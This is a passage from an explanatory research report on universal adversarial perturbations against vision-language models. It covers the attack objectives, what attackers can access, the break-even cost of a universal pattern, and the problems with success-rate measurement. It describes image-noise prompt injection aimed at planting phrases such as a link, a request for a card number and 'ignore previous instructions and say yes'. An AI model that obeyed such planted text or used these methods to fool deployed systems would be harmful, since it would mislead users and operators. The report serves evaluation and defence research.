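# Measuring the Cost-Efficiency of Universal Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language Models

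## What is a universal attack on a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a picture fits a caption. Others answer questions about a photograph or read a screenshot for a software agent. An adversarial attack makes such a model fail through a small, deliberate change to its input, often one that a person would overlook. Most attacks compute a new change for every picture, but a universal attack computes a single change, such as a faint noise pattern or a patch, and reuses it across many pictures, prompts or tasks.

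Reusing one pattern can reduce the resources an attack requires. The reduction depends on how widely the pattern works and how much of the model the attacker can access, and both depend on how a VLM processes an image.

### How a picture reaches the language model

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a brightness level from 0 to 255 in three colours. A vision encoder turns this grid into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It first cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into one vector. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) gives patches of 16 by 16 pixels as an example. A stack of transformer layers then mixes information between the patches, so the final vectors reflect the content of the scene as well as local brightness.

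Many encoders were trained with CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in a shared space. It was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each step had more than a billion false pairs. To classify a photograph, a user encodes a list of candidate descriptions and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP does not generate text, so an attack on it only has to move the image's vector away from the correct caption's.

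A vision-language assistant combines an image encoder with a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the assistant LLaVA, which multiplies the output of CLIP's image encoder by a trained matrix so that the image vectors have the same length as the language model's word vectors. In the later LLaVA-1.5, one image becomes 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the connecting layer expands each vector to 5,120 numbers, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). The language model receives these "visual tokens" alongside the tokens of the user's question and generates its answer one token at a time based on both. The open model Qwen2.5-VL also places an image's patch vectors in the context in the same way as other token vectors, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

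Liu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights frozen throughout LLaVA's training, so LLaVA uses the public CLIP encoder unchanged. An attacker who finds a weakness in that encoder has therefore found one in LLaVA.

Recent models keep the general layout, but some don't keep the encoder frozen. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same chain of encoder, small connecting network and language model. The connecting network merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token, and features from three depths of the encoder also feed into the first three layers of the language model. The Qwen team started from a public encoder and trained it further, so a perturbation made on the public version may not work on the new one. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5, which learned from interleaved text, images and video, still uses a vision encoder to turn images into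 visual tokens.

### The universal objective

An adversarial perturbation δ is an array of the same size as the image, which the attacker adds to the image pixel by pixel. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the standard formulation. In an untargeted attack, the attacker seeks the δ that moves the output furthest from the correct answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks the δ that brings the output closest to a chosen answer. Both attacks must keep δ within a perturbation budget ε, usually measured by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any colour value in the image. At ε = 16/255, each value can change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. A patch attack instead changes only a small area of the image, but by any amount.

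The step from an ordinary attack to a universal one is an average. For N images x, M prompts p, a model f and a target answer y*, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L\big(f(x_i+\delta,\,p_j),\,y^{*}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where the loss L is small when the output is close to y*. For an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises instead and puts the correct answer to each image and prompt in the place of y*. The procedure is mostly gradient descent. The attacker draws a few images and prompts, computes the loss, moves δ a small step in the direction that improves it, cuts back any pixel that has gone over the budget, and repeats. The real test comes afterwards, on images and prompts that played no part in the optimisation.

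An image-specific attack solves the same problem with N = 1, and starts afresh for the next picture. It has an advantage that follows from the mathematics alone. Write Lᵢ(δ) for the loss on image i. Then

$$\min_{\delta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}L_i(\delta)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{\delta}L_i(\delta)$$

because the right-hand side may choose a different δ for each image. At the same budget and on the same model, the best universal perturbation can at most equal the best set of image-specific ones. The universal attacker gives up some strength in exchange for reuse. How much is an empirical matter, and the inequality says nothing about other models, where a pattern fitted closely to one image and one network may do badly.

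In practice the loss often depends on only a small part of the model. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) attacks CLIP encoders by minimising the average similarity between an image's vector with δ and its vector without δ. For a targeted attack, it maximises the similarity between the vector with δ and that of a chosen sentence. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pushes apart certain internal vectors in the encoder's middle layers. Its optimisation needs neither prompts nor the language model, which saves a good deal of computation. However, choosing which layers to target involved running the language model beforehand, and a full count of the computation would include that.

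The idea is older than VLMs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016; published at CVPR 2017) demonstrated it on image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label. The algorithm goes through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, it adds the smallest change that would flip the label, then shrinks the result to the permitted size. With 10,000 images and a limit of 10 brightness levels, it produced patterns that changed the label on 78 to 94 per cent of 50,000 other images, depending on the network. Even 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, gave a pattern that flipped more than 30 per cent of labels on GoogLeNet. Work on VLMs came much later, and *LAMP* (2026), which builds universal perturbations for requests containing several images, describes it as still limited.

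### Universal across what?

The objective sums over images and prompts, but a paper that calls its attack "universal" may average over only one of them. It may also claim that the attack can be reused across tasks or models, neither of which appears in the formula. The word can therefore refer to four separate claims, one each about images, prompts, tasks and models.

"Universal" originally meant that a single pattern works across many images. Kim and colleagues optimised one pattern on 200,000 photographs and added it to 5,000 others. By their similarity measure, LLaVA-1.5 gave a substantially different caption for 95.3 per cent of the 5,000, compared with 9.2 per cent when they asked it twice about the unaltered picture.

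An attack is universal across prompts if it works however the user words the question. A method by Rahmatullaev and colleagues, which Liu and Lao (2026) reuse in *VisInject*, optimises a single image to make the model output a chosen phrase. Each optimisation step uses one question picked at random from a pool of 60 harmless ones. The result is a standalone picture that does not look like a real photograph, rather than an overlay for other pictures. To apply the attack to ordinary photos, Liu and Lao had to add a second network that converts the picture into faint noise.

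To be universal across tasks, a perturbation has to degrade a model's performance on different kinds of task. *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested one noise pattern together with one substituted word on image-text retrieval, captioning, visual grounding (finding the region that a phrase describes) and visual entailment (deciding whether a picture supports a sentence). Success on one task does not reliably predict success on another. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with the assistant InstructBLIP, the universal pattern altered 99.1 per cent of captions, but the model's score on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, fell only from 75.6 to 46.8. Its score on the science questions of another benchmark fell from 54.3 to 44.6. The same method reduced LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score from 80.0 to 0.3.

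Universality across models, usually called transfer, also comes in weaker and stronger forms. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because a pattern made on the classifier VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of five other networks. Kim and colleagues showed that one pattern works on both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. These assistants have different language models but share the vision encoder the pattern was made for, which makes the transfer less surprising. Huang and colleagues attempt a stronger form, using as many as 64 different CLIP encoders to make a perturbation meant to fool encoders outside the pool and assistants built on them.

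The word "universal" in a paper's title often refers to only one of these. Kim and colleagues point out that a well-known "universal" attack by Qi and colleagues generalises over text prompts but not over images, and call that a fundamentally different setting from theirs. Huang and colleagues make the broadest claim of the group, transfer across data, domains, models and tasks all at once, but they do not include prompts. The success rate of up to 81 per cent that Liu and Lao cite for Rahmatullaev and colleagues' attack is for one image under many questions. It is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 95.3 per cent, which is for one pattern on many images under a single question.

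### What the attacker can reach

With white-box access, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute gradients through it. The white-box experiments in *Forbid Your Attention* (2026) use gradients, output probabilities, internal activations, the visual encoder's parameters and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). An attacker can get this access only if the weights are public, or through theft or an insider.

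An attacker without the victim model's weights can develop the attack on surrogate models, which are open models that stand in for the victim. Liu and Lao assume an attacker who has two to four open VLMs and no contact with the deployed system until the attack itself, so the attack succeeds only if it transfers from the surrogates to the victim.

With query-only access, the attacker can only send inputs to the victim model and see its outputs. The attacker tries many slightly different versions of an image, notes which ones move the answer in the desired direction, and uses these to estimate the gradient, which it could compute directly if it had the weights. In the strictest case, which *Forbid Your Attention* also tests, the service returns only its final text.

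The literature calls both surrogate and query attacks "black-box", which complicates cost accounting because a surrogate attack uses the attacker's own computing time, while a query attack uses requests that the victim's operator can count, charge for and block. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, describes its setting as black-box and relies entirely on a surrogate. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "black-box" for query-only access and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge such as the logits, the raw scores behind each output token. By that definition, the attack in *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is gray-box because it assumes a service that returns logits, although the paper labels it black-box. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate,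 16 count as white-box, 4 as gray-box, 9 as mixed and 36 as black-box, so the largest group combines attacks with quite different costs.

Kim and colleagues' attack doesn't fit neatly under any of the labels, because optimising the pattern requires the encoder's weights but not the language model's. When an assistant contains a frozen public encoder, as LLaVA does, an attacker can have white-box access to the encoder while the rest of the system stays closed.

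### Fixed and marginal cost

Suppose that making a universal perturbation costs F, that applying it to one more image costs m, and that an image-specific attack costs c per image. For n images the universal attacker spends F + mn and the image-specific attacker spends cn. The two are level at

$$n^{*}=\frac{F}{c-m}$$

and beyond that number the universal attack is cheaper. F is the fixed cost, spent once. The marginal cost m is almost nothing, because, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stressed, a new image needs only an addition, while an image-specific attack has to solve a new optimisation problem from scratch. The costs may be computing time, money or queries, and the break-even point can differ for each.

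Kim and colleagues went through their 200,000 images three times to optimise their universal pattern, processing 600,000 images in total. If an image-specific attack on the same encoder took 100 steps per picture (an assumed figure), attacking about 6,000 pictures separately would take roughly as much computation. The universal pattern is therefore no use to an attacker who wants to spoil one particular photograph, but it would quickly save computation for someone who can alter every upload to a busy website.

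The split is less clear for some methods. Liu and Lao's second network has to process each universal picture once to produce the noise, but adding that noise to a photo then takes almost no computation. They used a network that its developers had already trained, so their own budget leaves out the large fixed cost of training it. Huang and colleagues have published a collection of their perturbations, and an attacker who downloads one that works has no fixed cost beyond testing it. If the victim switches to a newly trained encoder, however, the attacker may have to incur F again.

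"Efficiency" here means how much the attacker achieves for the resources used. Attacks that slow a model down by making it write needlessly long answers, such as that of Wang and colleagues, are also called "efficiency" attacks, but they are a different subject.

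## What counts as a success?

Researchers count computing hours and queries in much the same way, but they don't agree on what counts as a successful attack. They report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack met a stated criterion, and they use at least five different criteria. The same perturbation can score close to 100 per cent under one criterion and close to zero under another, so the cost per success also depends on the criterion.

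### Five criteria

For models such as CLIP, the usual criterion is failed retrieval at rank 1. The model ranks a pool of captions by their similarity to a picture, and the attack succeeds if a wrong caption comes first. Papers differ in which picture-caption pairs they count. Fang and colleagues divide by the pairs that the model matched correctly before the attack, and *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) likewise measures deviations from the victim model's correct decisions. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (2024) gives the rate as the percentage of adversarial examples that deceive the model, which leaves unclear whether pairs the model already had wrong are counted. If a model matches 600 of 1,000 pairs correctly and an attack makes it fail on 420 of those, the success rate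 is 70 per cent of the 600. Including the 400 pairs it already had wrong, the model now fails on 820 of the 1,000.

For assistants that answer questions, researchers can compare accuracy on a standard test with and without the perturbation. This needs no judge, because the test comes with the right answers, but the scores have to be compared with what guessing would earn. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture, fell from 88.1 to 51.6. Random guessing would score about 50, so the attack removed nearly all of the model's accuracy above chance, even though the score fell much less than on VQAv2, where it collapsed almost completely. Some questions also depend less on the picture than others. InstructBLIP's and Qwen2.5-VL's scores on multiple-choice science questions fell much less than their captioning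 scores, probably because these models could answer many of the questions from the text.

Captions have no single right answer, so Kim and colleagues compare what the model writes about a picture before and after the attack. CLIP's text encoder turns both answers into vectors, and the attack succeeds if their cosine similarity falls below a threshold. The threshold is 0.9 or 0.8 for short answers naming the main object, and 0.7 or 0.6 for captions. With a similarity measure, a change from "dog" to "Maltese" doesn't count as a successful attack.

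A fourth criterion is a similarity score from a language model. In a targeted attack, the victim model typically describes both the attacked picture and the attacker's target picture, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Under the judging prompt in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), descriptions should score higher if they share a main subject, and a shared context or topic also helps. The pass mark is 0.5 in that paper and in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), and 0.3 in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026).

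The choice of success criterion matters a good deal for universal attacks. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made one pattern for each target picture and tested it on photographs not used in the optimisation. On GPT-4o they report a success rate of 61.7 per cent at a pass mark of 0.3, with an average similarity of 0.27. Since no score can be negative, these figures imply that at most about 45 per cent of the answers reached 0.5. The same answers matched at least one of three keywords for the target picture in 52.0 per cent of cases, and all three in 9.9 per cent.

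The strictest criterion requires the attacker's chosen phrase to appear in the answer. It suits an attacker who wants to plant a web address or an instruction, and a plain text search can check it.

### Disturbed answers and delivered phrases

Liu and Lao applied a loose and a strict criterion to the same answers in *VisInject*. They chose seven target phrases, among them "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number". For each phrase, they optimised one universal picture on each of three groups of two, three and four open VLMs, which gave 21 pictures. The second network turned each picture into faint noise (ε = 16/255), which they added to seven images: three photographs and four screenshots or documents. They asked every model in the group used to optimise the picture 15 harmless questions, and paired each answer with the same model's answer to the clean image. This gave 7 × 7 ×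 (2 + 3 + 4) × 15 = 6,615 pairs. They tested each picture only on models used to optimise it, which is an easier task than attacking an unfamiliar model.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded each pair on two scales. The influence scale records how much the answer changed: not at all, slightly, substantially or completely. The injection scale records how much of the target phrase appeared: nothing, a fragment of its theme, a related expression, or the phrase itself. A simple program also marked an answer as disturbed whenever its text similarity to the clean answer fell below 0.85.

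By the program's measure, 66.4 per cent of answers were different enough to count as disturbed. The judging model, which ignores changes in wording alone, put 46.6 per cent in the top two grades of influence. Only 50 answers (0.756 per cent) contained any trace of the target. Of these, 31 had a thematic fragment, such as "PRESIDENT" when the target phrase was about a rigged election, and 17 had a related expression, such as "account number" for "card number". The other two (0.030 per cent of all answers) contained the target phrase itself. The success rate was therefore about two in three for an attacker who only wants to spoil descriptions, but about one in 3,300 for one who wants to plant a link.

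The 66.4 per cent is an average over four very different models. BLIP-2 supplied 2,205 of the pairs, a third of the total, and its answers never changed. The other three models changed theirs in 99.5 per cent of cases. Liu and Lao's appendix shows that BLIP-2 repeated the question with or without the attack, so its answers didn't depend on the picture and couldn't change with it. Liu and Lao instead treat the zero as robustness, and suggest that the narrow link between BLIP-2's encoder and its language model, which passes on only 32 vectors, filters out the noise. But InstructBLIP also has this kind of link, and Kim and colleagues' pattern changed nearly all of its captions. BLIP-2's pairs are better left out, which raises the share of answers with any trace of the target to 1.1 per cent.

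Both verbatim hits came from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on one screenshot of code with noise made for the web address. In the answer that Liu and Lao print, the model misidentified the code editor as a web browser and then wrote "http://www.example.com". That address is the standard placeholder in technical writing, so a model that misidentifies the image as a browser might produce it without any influence from the hidden phrase. Comparing with the clean image can't rule this out. A better control would be to search for the address in answers to images whose noise was made for the other six phrases.

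### Answers that change without an attack

Many assistants pick each word partly at random, so asking the same question twice can give two different answers. The clean rate is the share of unattacked inputs that would count as successes for this reason. Kim and colleagues measured it by drawing two answers to the same unaltered picture and applying the same threshold as for the attack. In the classification table of the 2026 version of their paper, at a threshold of 0.9, LLaVA-1.5 has an attack success rate of 96.1 per cent and a clean rate of 9.4 per cent. For MiniGPT-4, the rates are 89.9 and 42.5 per cent, so nearly half of the attack's apparent successes could occur without an attack.

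A simple correction exists. Let *a* be the attacked rate, *c* the clean rate and *s* the share of answers that the attack changes by its own effect. If the attack and the model's random variation act independently, an answer stays the same only when neither changes it:

$$1-a=(1-s)(1-c)\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

The table shows this formula's results for Kim and colleagues' universal pattern and for a baseline that pushes the encoder's final output away from its original value.

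| Model | Clean rate | Universal pattern, reported | Universal pattern, corrected | Baseline, reported | Baseline, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 3.5% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 23.3% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.4% | 96.4% | 95.5% | 78.8% | 73.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 42.5% | 89.9% | 82.4% | 45.1% | 4.5% |

The correction makes little difference for a strong attack on a stable model, but it removes nine tenths of the baseline's reported success on MiniGPT-4.

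The independence assumption may be wrong. An ambiguous picture probably makes an answer both unstable and easy to change, and if so, the formula subtracts too much. Without any assumption about the overlap, *s* can lie anywhere between *a* − *c* and *a*. For LLaVA-1.5 the range is 86.7 to 96.1 per cent, which still supports a firm conclusion. For MiniGPT-4 it is 47.4 to 89.9 per cent, so the corrected figure of 82.4 depends heavily on assuming independence.

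Unaltered pictures can meet other criteria for success too, in some cases very often. Kim and colleagues also count an attack as successful when the label closest to the model's answer is not the picture's true label. LLaVA-1.5 meets that condition on 78.0 per cent of unaltered pictures, presumably because it often answers with a general word where the label names a breed or a type. When they asked GPT-4o to rate the damage to captions from 1 (no change in meaning) to 10, the average score for pairs of clean captions ranged from about 2 to 3.2, depending on the model.

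Liu and Lao avoided random variation by making each model always choose its most likely next word, but their program could still mark harmless rewording as a disturbance. It marked every answer from Qwen2-VL-2B as disturbed, while the judging model found a substantial change in only 56.2 per cent. Random noise of the same strength would be a useful control, because it would show how much of the rewording any noise can cause.

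### Judges that make mistakes

The clean-rate correction is a special case of a more general formula. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, derive it for jailbreaks, attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. If a judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly passes a share *f* of the failures, the expected measured rate is

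$$a=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true rate. Setting *t* to 1 and *f* to the clean rate gives the earlier correction. The formula also shows why a judge's overall accuracy is not enough. In an example of theirs, two systems have the same true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the outputs of each. The measured rates still come out at 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge passes too many failures on one system and misses too many successes on the other.

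Results from Yuan and colleagues, whose attacks are image-specific, may contain a case of this. Four older attacks score between 0 and 2 per cent on eleven of the models they tested, but between 9 and 16 per cent on Gemma-3-27B. Yet the strongest attacks do worse on Gemma than on any other model. Gemma is therefore unlikely to be unusually easy to attack, and it may instead write descriptions that the judge tends to find alike. Comparing its descriptions of the unattacked source pictures with those of the target pictures would show whether this is so.

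The largest check of automated judges against human labels was done on text models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had classed as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample was hard because it contained only answers that one judge had already classed as harmful, and harmfulness is harder to assess than whether two captions describe the same thing. The accuracy figures therefore don't carry over to VLMs, but the kinds of error may well, especially as attacked VLMs often produce repetitive or garbled text. In one comparison, an attack that samples many answers and keeps the most promising had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives. They also found that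 the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label for some types of request.

Such shared errors weaken the calibration in VisInject. Liu and Lao compared DeepSeek's grades with those of a "human labeller", but this labeller was Claude Opus 4.7, another AI model. The two models' grades had a Cohen's κ of 0.77 on the injection scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the grades are reproducible, but a person might still grade differently.

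The calibration set is also small for such a rare event. It held 110 pairs, and DeepSeek raised no false alarms on the roughly 100 where Claude found no trace of the target. Zero errors in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, and a rate below 1 per cent would be enough to produce all 50 reported traces. DeepSeek may also have graded some answers too low, as it did with two of the three related expressions in the set and two of the six thematic fragments. The answers are public, so a person could check the 50 in about an hour, but finding missed cases would take much longer. The count of verbatim hits is more reliable, because anyone can check it with a text search.

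### Two successes in 6,615

Even if the judge made no mistakes, the measured success rate of 0.030 per cent (two hits in 6,615 answers) would still be subject to sampling error. If the answers were independent, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 per cent confidence interval would be 0.004 to 0.109 per cent, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower than the measured one.

The answers are not independent, though. Liu and Lao paired seven images with seven phrases and collected 135 answers for each of the 49 combinations. Both hits came from the same combination, a screenshot of code and a web address, and whatever makes that pairing more likely to succeed affects all 135 of its answers. Survey statisticians account for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With an assumed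 ρ of 0.1, the 6,615 answers carry about as much information as 460 independent ones.

One can also treat each combination as a single trial. One of the 49 combinations produced a verbatim hit, which gives an exact interval of 0.05 to 10.9 per cent. Even this interval is too narrow, because each image and each phrase appears in seven combinations, so the trials are not independent. A claim about images in general rests on seven images, one of which produced a hit, and the interval for one in seven is 0.4 to 58 per cent. Asking more questions about the same seven images would hardly narrow it.

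These percentages also measure different things. VisInject's two hits are 0.030 per cent of answers, but they involve two of the 147 attacked images, or 1.4 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same ambiguity in jailbreak research, where some papers count a single attempt per request and others count a success if any of several hundred attempts works. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98 per cent. For an attacker whose image will reach thousands of users, the chance of at least one hit may be the relevant figure, but it isn't comparable with a rate per answer.

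### Can one figure rank attacks?

Despite these problems, a single success rate might still be enough to rank attacks. If every attack is tested on the same victim with the same pictures and judge, the errors should affect all of them alike. The clean-rate correction supports this because, for a fixed victim, (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) rises whenever *a* rises, so it never changes the order. The main results of Lu and colleagues also support it. On new photographs, their attack beat five others on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude on all five measures.

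When attacks have similar scores, their ranking is more likely to change with the measure of success. On Claude, the universal attack UnivIntruder beats a universal baseline by 10.9 to 8.7 per cent at the pass mark of 0.3, but loses on average similarity by 0.03 to 0.05. On the photographs used in the optimisation, Lu and colleagues' pattern beats the image-specific FOA-Attack by 25.0 to 18.0 per cent at the pass mark, but FOA-Attack leads by 18.6 to 17.8 per cent in matching at least one keyword. Other leads are too small to establish a ranking. On 1,000 picture pairs, Yuan and colleagues' attack scores 67.4 per cent on Gemini-2.5-flash and its nearest rival scores 65.9 per cent, but the standard error of that difference is about 2 points if the two samples are independent.

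A single figure is worse at comparing victims. By the reported rates, MiniGPT-4 is almost twice as vulnerable as InstructBLIP to Kim and colleagues' baseline, but by the corrected rates it is less than a quarter as vulnerable. The mix of victims alone can also create a ranking. Liu and Lao report that noise made with larger surrogate groups disturbs more answers: 50.0 per cent for two models, 66.2 for three and 74.7 for four. But they tested each group's noise on the group's own members, and BLIP-2, whose answers never changed, was one of the members each time. When its answers are excluded, the rate is at least 99 per cent for all three groups.

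The argument fails altogether when attackers have different goals. VisInject's disturbance rates for all seven phrases are between 66.2 and 66.5 per cent, too similar to distinguish the phrases. The number of answers containing traces of the target ranges from none in 945 for "ignore previous instructions and say yes" to 15 in 945 for the web address. One success rate can rank attacks that share a goal, a victim, a criterion and a test set, if the judge errs equally on all of them and the gap exceeds the sampling error. It can't show the cost of planting a phrase if the experiment measured only disturbed answers.

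## How does success depend on the size of the change?

Two attacks with the same goal, victim and success criterion still aren't comparable if one is allowed to change the image more than the other. Nearly every paper therefore sets a perturbation budget, which limits the size of the change. But researchers measure size in several ways, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another.

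### Measures of size

By the L∞ norm, a pattern that shifts one colour value by 16 levels is as large as one that shifts all of them by 16. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, counts every value. For an image with d colour values, the two norms constrain each other only loosely:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ \le\ \|\delta\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A 224 × 224 pixel image with three colour channels has 150,528 values, and the square root of 150,528 is about 388. If each value ranges from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 16/255 can have an L2 norm anywhere from 0.06 to 24.3.

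The usual measure of a patch's size is the share of the picture it covers. A patch of 22 × 22 pixels covers about 1 per cent of this picture. If it changes every value inside it by half the brightness range, its L2 norm is about 19, somewhat less than that of a pattern that changes every value in the picture by 16/255. The patch's L∞ norm is eight times the pattern's, but its area is only about a hundredth as large. No formula can convert one limit into another, because each measure leaves out something that the others include.

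Some attacks also alter the text, and they measure that change by the number of words replaced. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* swaps a word in each text for the same fixed replacement, and its budget is the number of swaps. DO-UAP, from *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, may replace one word per sentence. In its printed examples the new word is "biennial", so a man wears "a biennial hat". Most readers would notice that, and there is no way to convert an odd word into an equivalent change in pixel brightness.

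Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error (MSE) of the pixels in decibels, and a higher value means a fainter change. If every value changes by 16 levels, the MSE is 16², and

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{16^2}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{16}\approx 24.0\ \text{dB}$$

The lowest PSNR that a limit of 16/255 allows is about 24.0 dB, which occurs when every pixel value changes by 16 levels. Liu and Lao measured about 25.2 dB for their noise at that limit, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 14 of the 16 levels allowed. Random noise spread evenly between −16 and +16 would give 28.8 dB.

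PSNR is the L2 norm on another scale, so it doesn't depend on where in the picture the change falls. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is meant to match human vision more closely. It compares the internal features that a trained image network computes for the two pictures, and a distance of 0 means no difference. At a limit of 12/255, *LAMP* reports an LPIPS distance of 0.021 for its own pattern and 0.068 for the best competing one.

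Perceptual distance can even fall when the pixel limit is removed. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) made image-specific perturbations that hide one object from a model. Against InstructBLIP, their attack had an LPIPS distance of 0.387 with a limit of 51/255, but only 0.127 with no limit. The model still detected the object in 7.9 per cent of cases with the limit and 10.5 per cent without it. The researchers point out that noise is easier to see on flat areas than on textured ones, a difference that a single pixel limit does not account for.

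### A universal attack at four budgets

The DO-UAP tests, from October 2024, show how much a universal attack gains from a larger budget. The researchers attacked a CLIP model on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, using a pattern optimised on that same model. Text retrieval means finding the caption for a picture, and image retrieval means finding the picture for a caption. The table adds the lowest possible PSNR at each limit and the gain in percentage points for each extra brightness level.

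| Limit | Lowest PSNR | Text retrieval, success | Gain per level | Image retrieval, success | Gain per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 56.5% | – | 65.4% | – |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 81.4% | 6.2 | 90.3% | 6.2 |
| 12/255 | 26.5 dB | 93.4% | 3.0 | 95.4% | 1.3 |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 96.9% | 0.9 | 97.4% | 0.5 |

In text retrieval, each brightness level added between 4 and 8 raises the attack's success about seven times as much as each level added between 12 and 16. The researchers describe a plateau above 12/255, but part of it arises because success cannot exceed 100 per cent. As the change grows from 4 to 16 levels, the share of correct matches that survive the attack falls from 43.5 to 18.6, 6.7 and 3.1 per cent, so each step of four levels still removes more than half of the remaining matches. Image retrieval does show a slowdown, with the same steps removing 72, 52 and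 43 per cent of the remaining matches.

Two summary figures can stand in for the whole curve. The normalised area under it is the average success over the tested range, with straight lines between the measured points. For success rates s at K limits:

$$A=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_K-\varepsilon_1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(\varepsilon_{k+1}-\varepsilon_k)\,\frac{s_k+s_{k+1}}{2}$$

This gives 83.8 per cent for text retrieval and 89.0 per cent for image retrieval. The average depends on the range of ε it covers. If success were zero at ε = 0, the average from 0 to 16/255 would be 69.9 per cent for text retrieval. Success at ε = 0 is probably above zero, because DO-UAP changes one word of the text at every budget. A test with the altered word and an unaltered image would measure success at ε = 0 and show how much of the success at 4/255 comes from the noise.

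The other summary is the smallest ε that reaches a chosen success rate. By the same straight-line estimate, DO-UAP needs 10.9 levels for 90 per cent success in text retrieval and 7.9 in image retrieval. This threshold is easier to interpret than the area because it measures how faint the noise can be. For a success rate of 50 per cent, though, the data show only that the smallest ε is below 4.

### Curves that rise and curves that stay flat

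In the 2026 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues plot a curve for their universal pattern that also generally rises. They report a meaningful effect at 8/255 and the highest success at 16/255. Under their criterion, the curve has to start at the clean rate, so including this part in the area under the curve would count the model's own variation as attack success.

*LAMP* likewise found little improvement above 12/255. Altering two of the pictures in a request instead of one gave much higher success at every budget, so an attacker who controls a second picture can use fainter noise.

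For some image-specific attacks, a larger budget hardly helps. In *Chain of Attack*, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) raised the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 and scored how closely each model's answer resembled the attacker's target text. The captioning model ViECap scored 44.2 on unaltered pictures, 82.3 at 8/255 and 82.5 at 32/255. LLaVA-7B scored 44.6, 48.7 and 49.3. So the attack on ViECap already worked at 8/255, while the attack on LLaVA barely worked even at 32/255. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that success generally rises with the budget, but that targeted attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision succeed about 2 per cent of the time at every budget tested. When success stays low at every budget, the attacker needs a different method or a better surrogate.

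### Why 8, 12 and 16?

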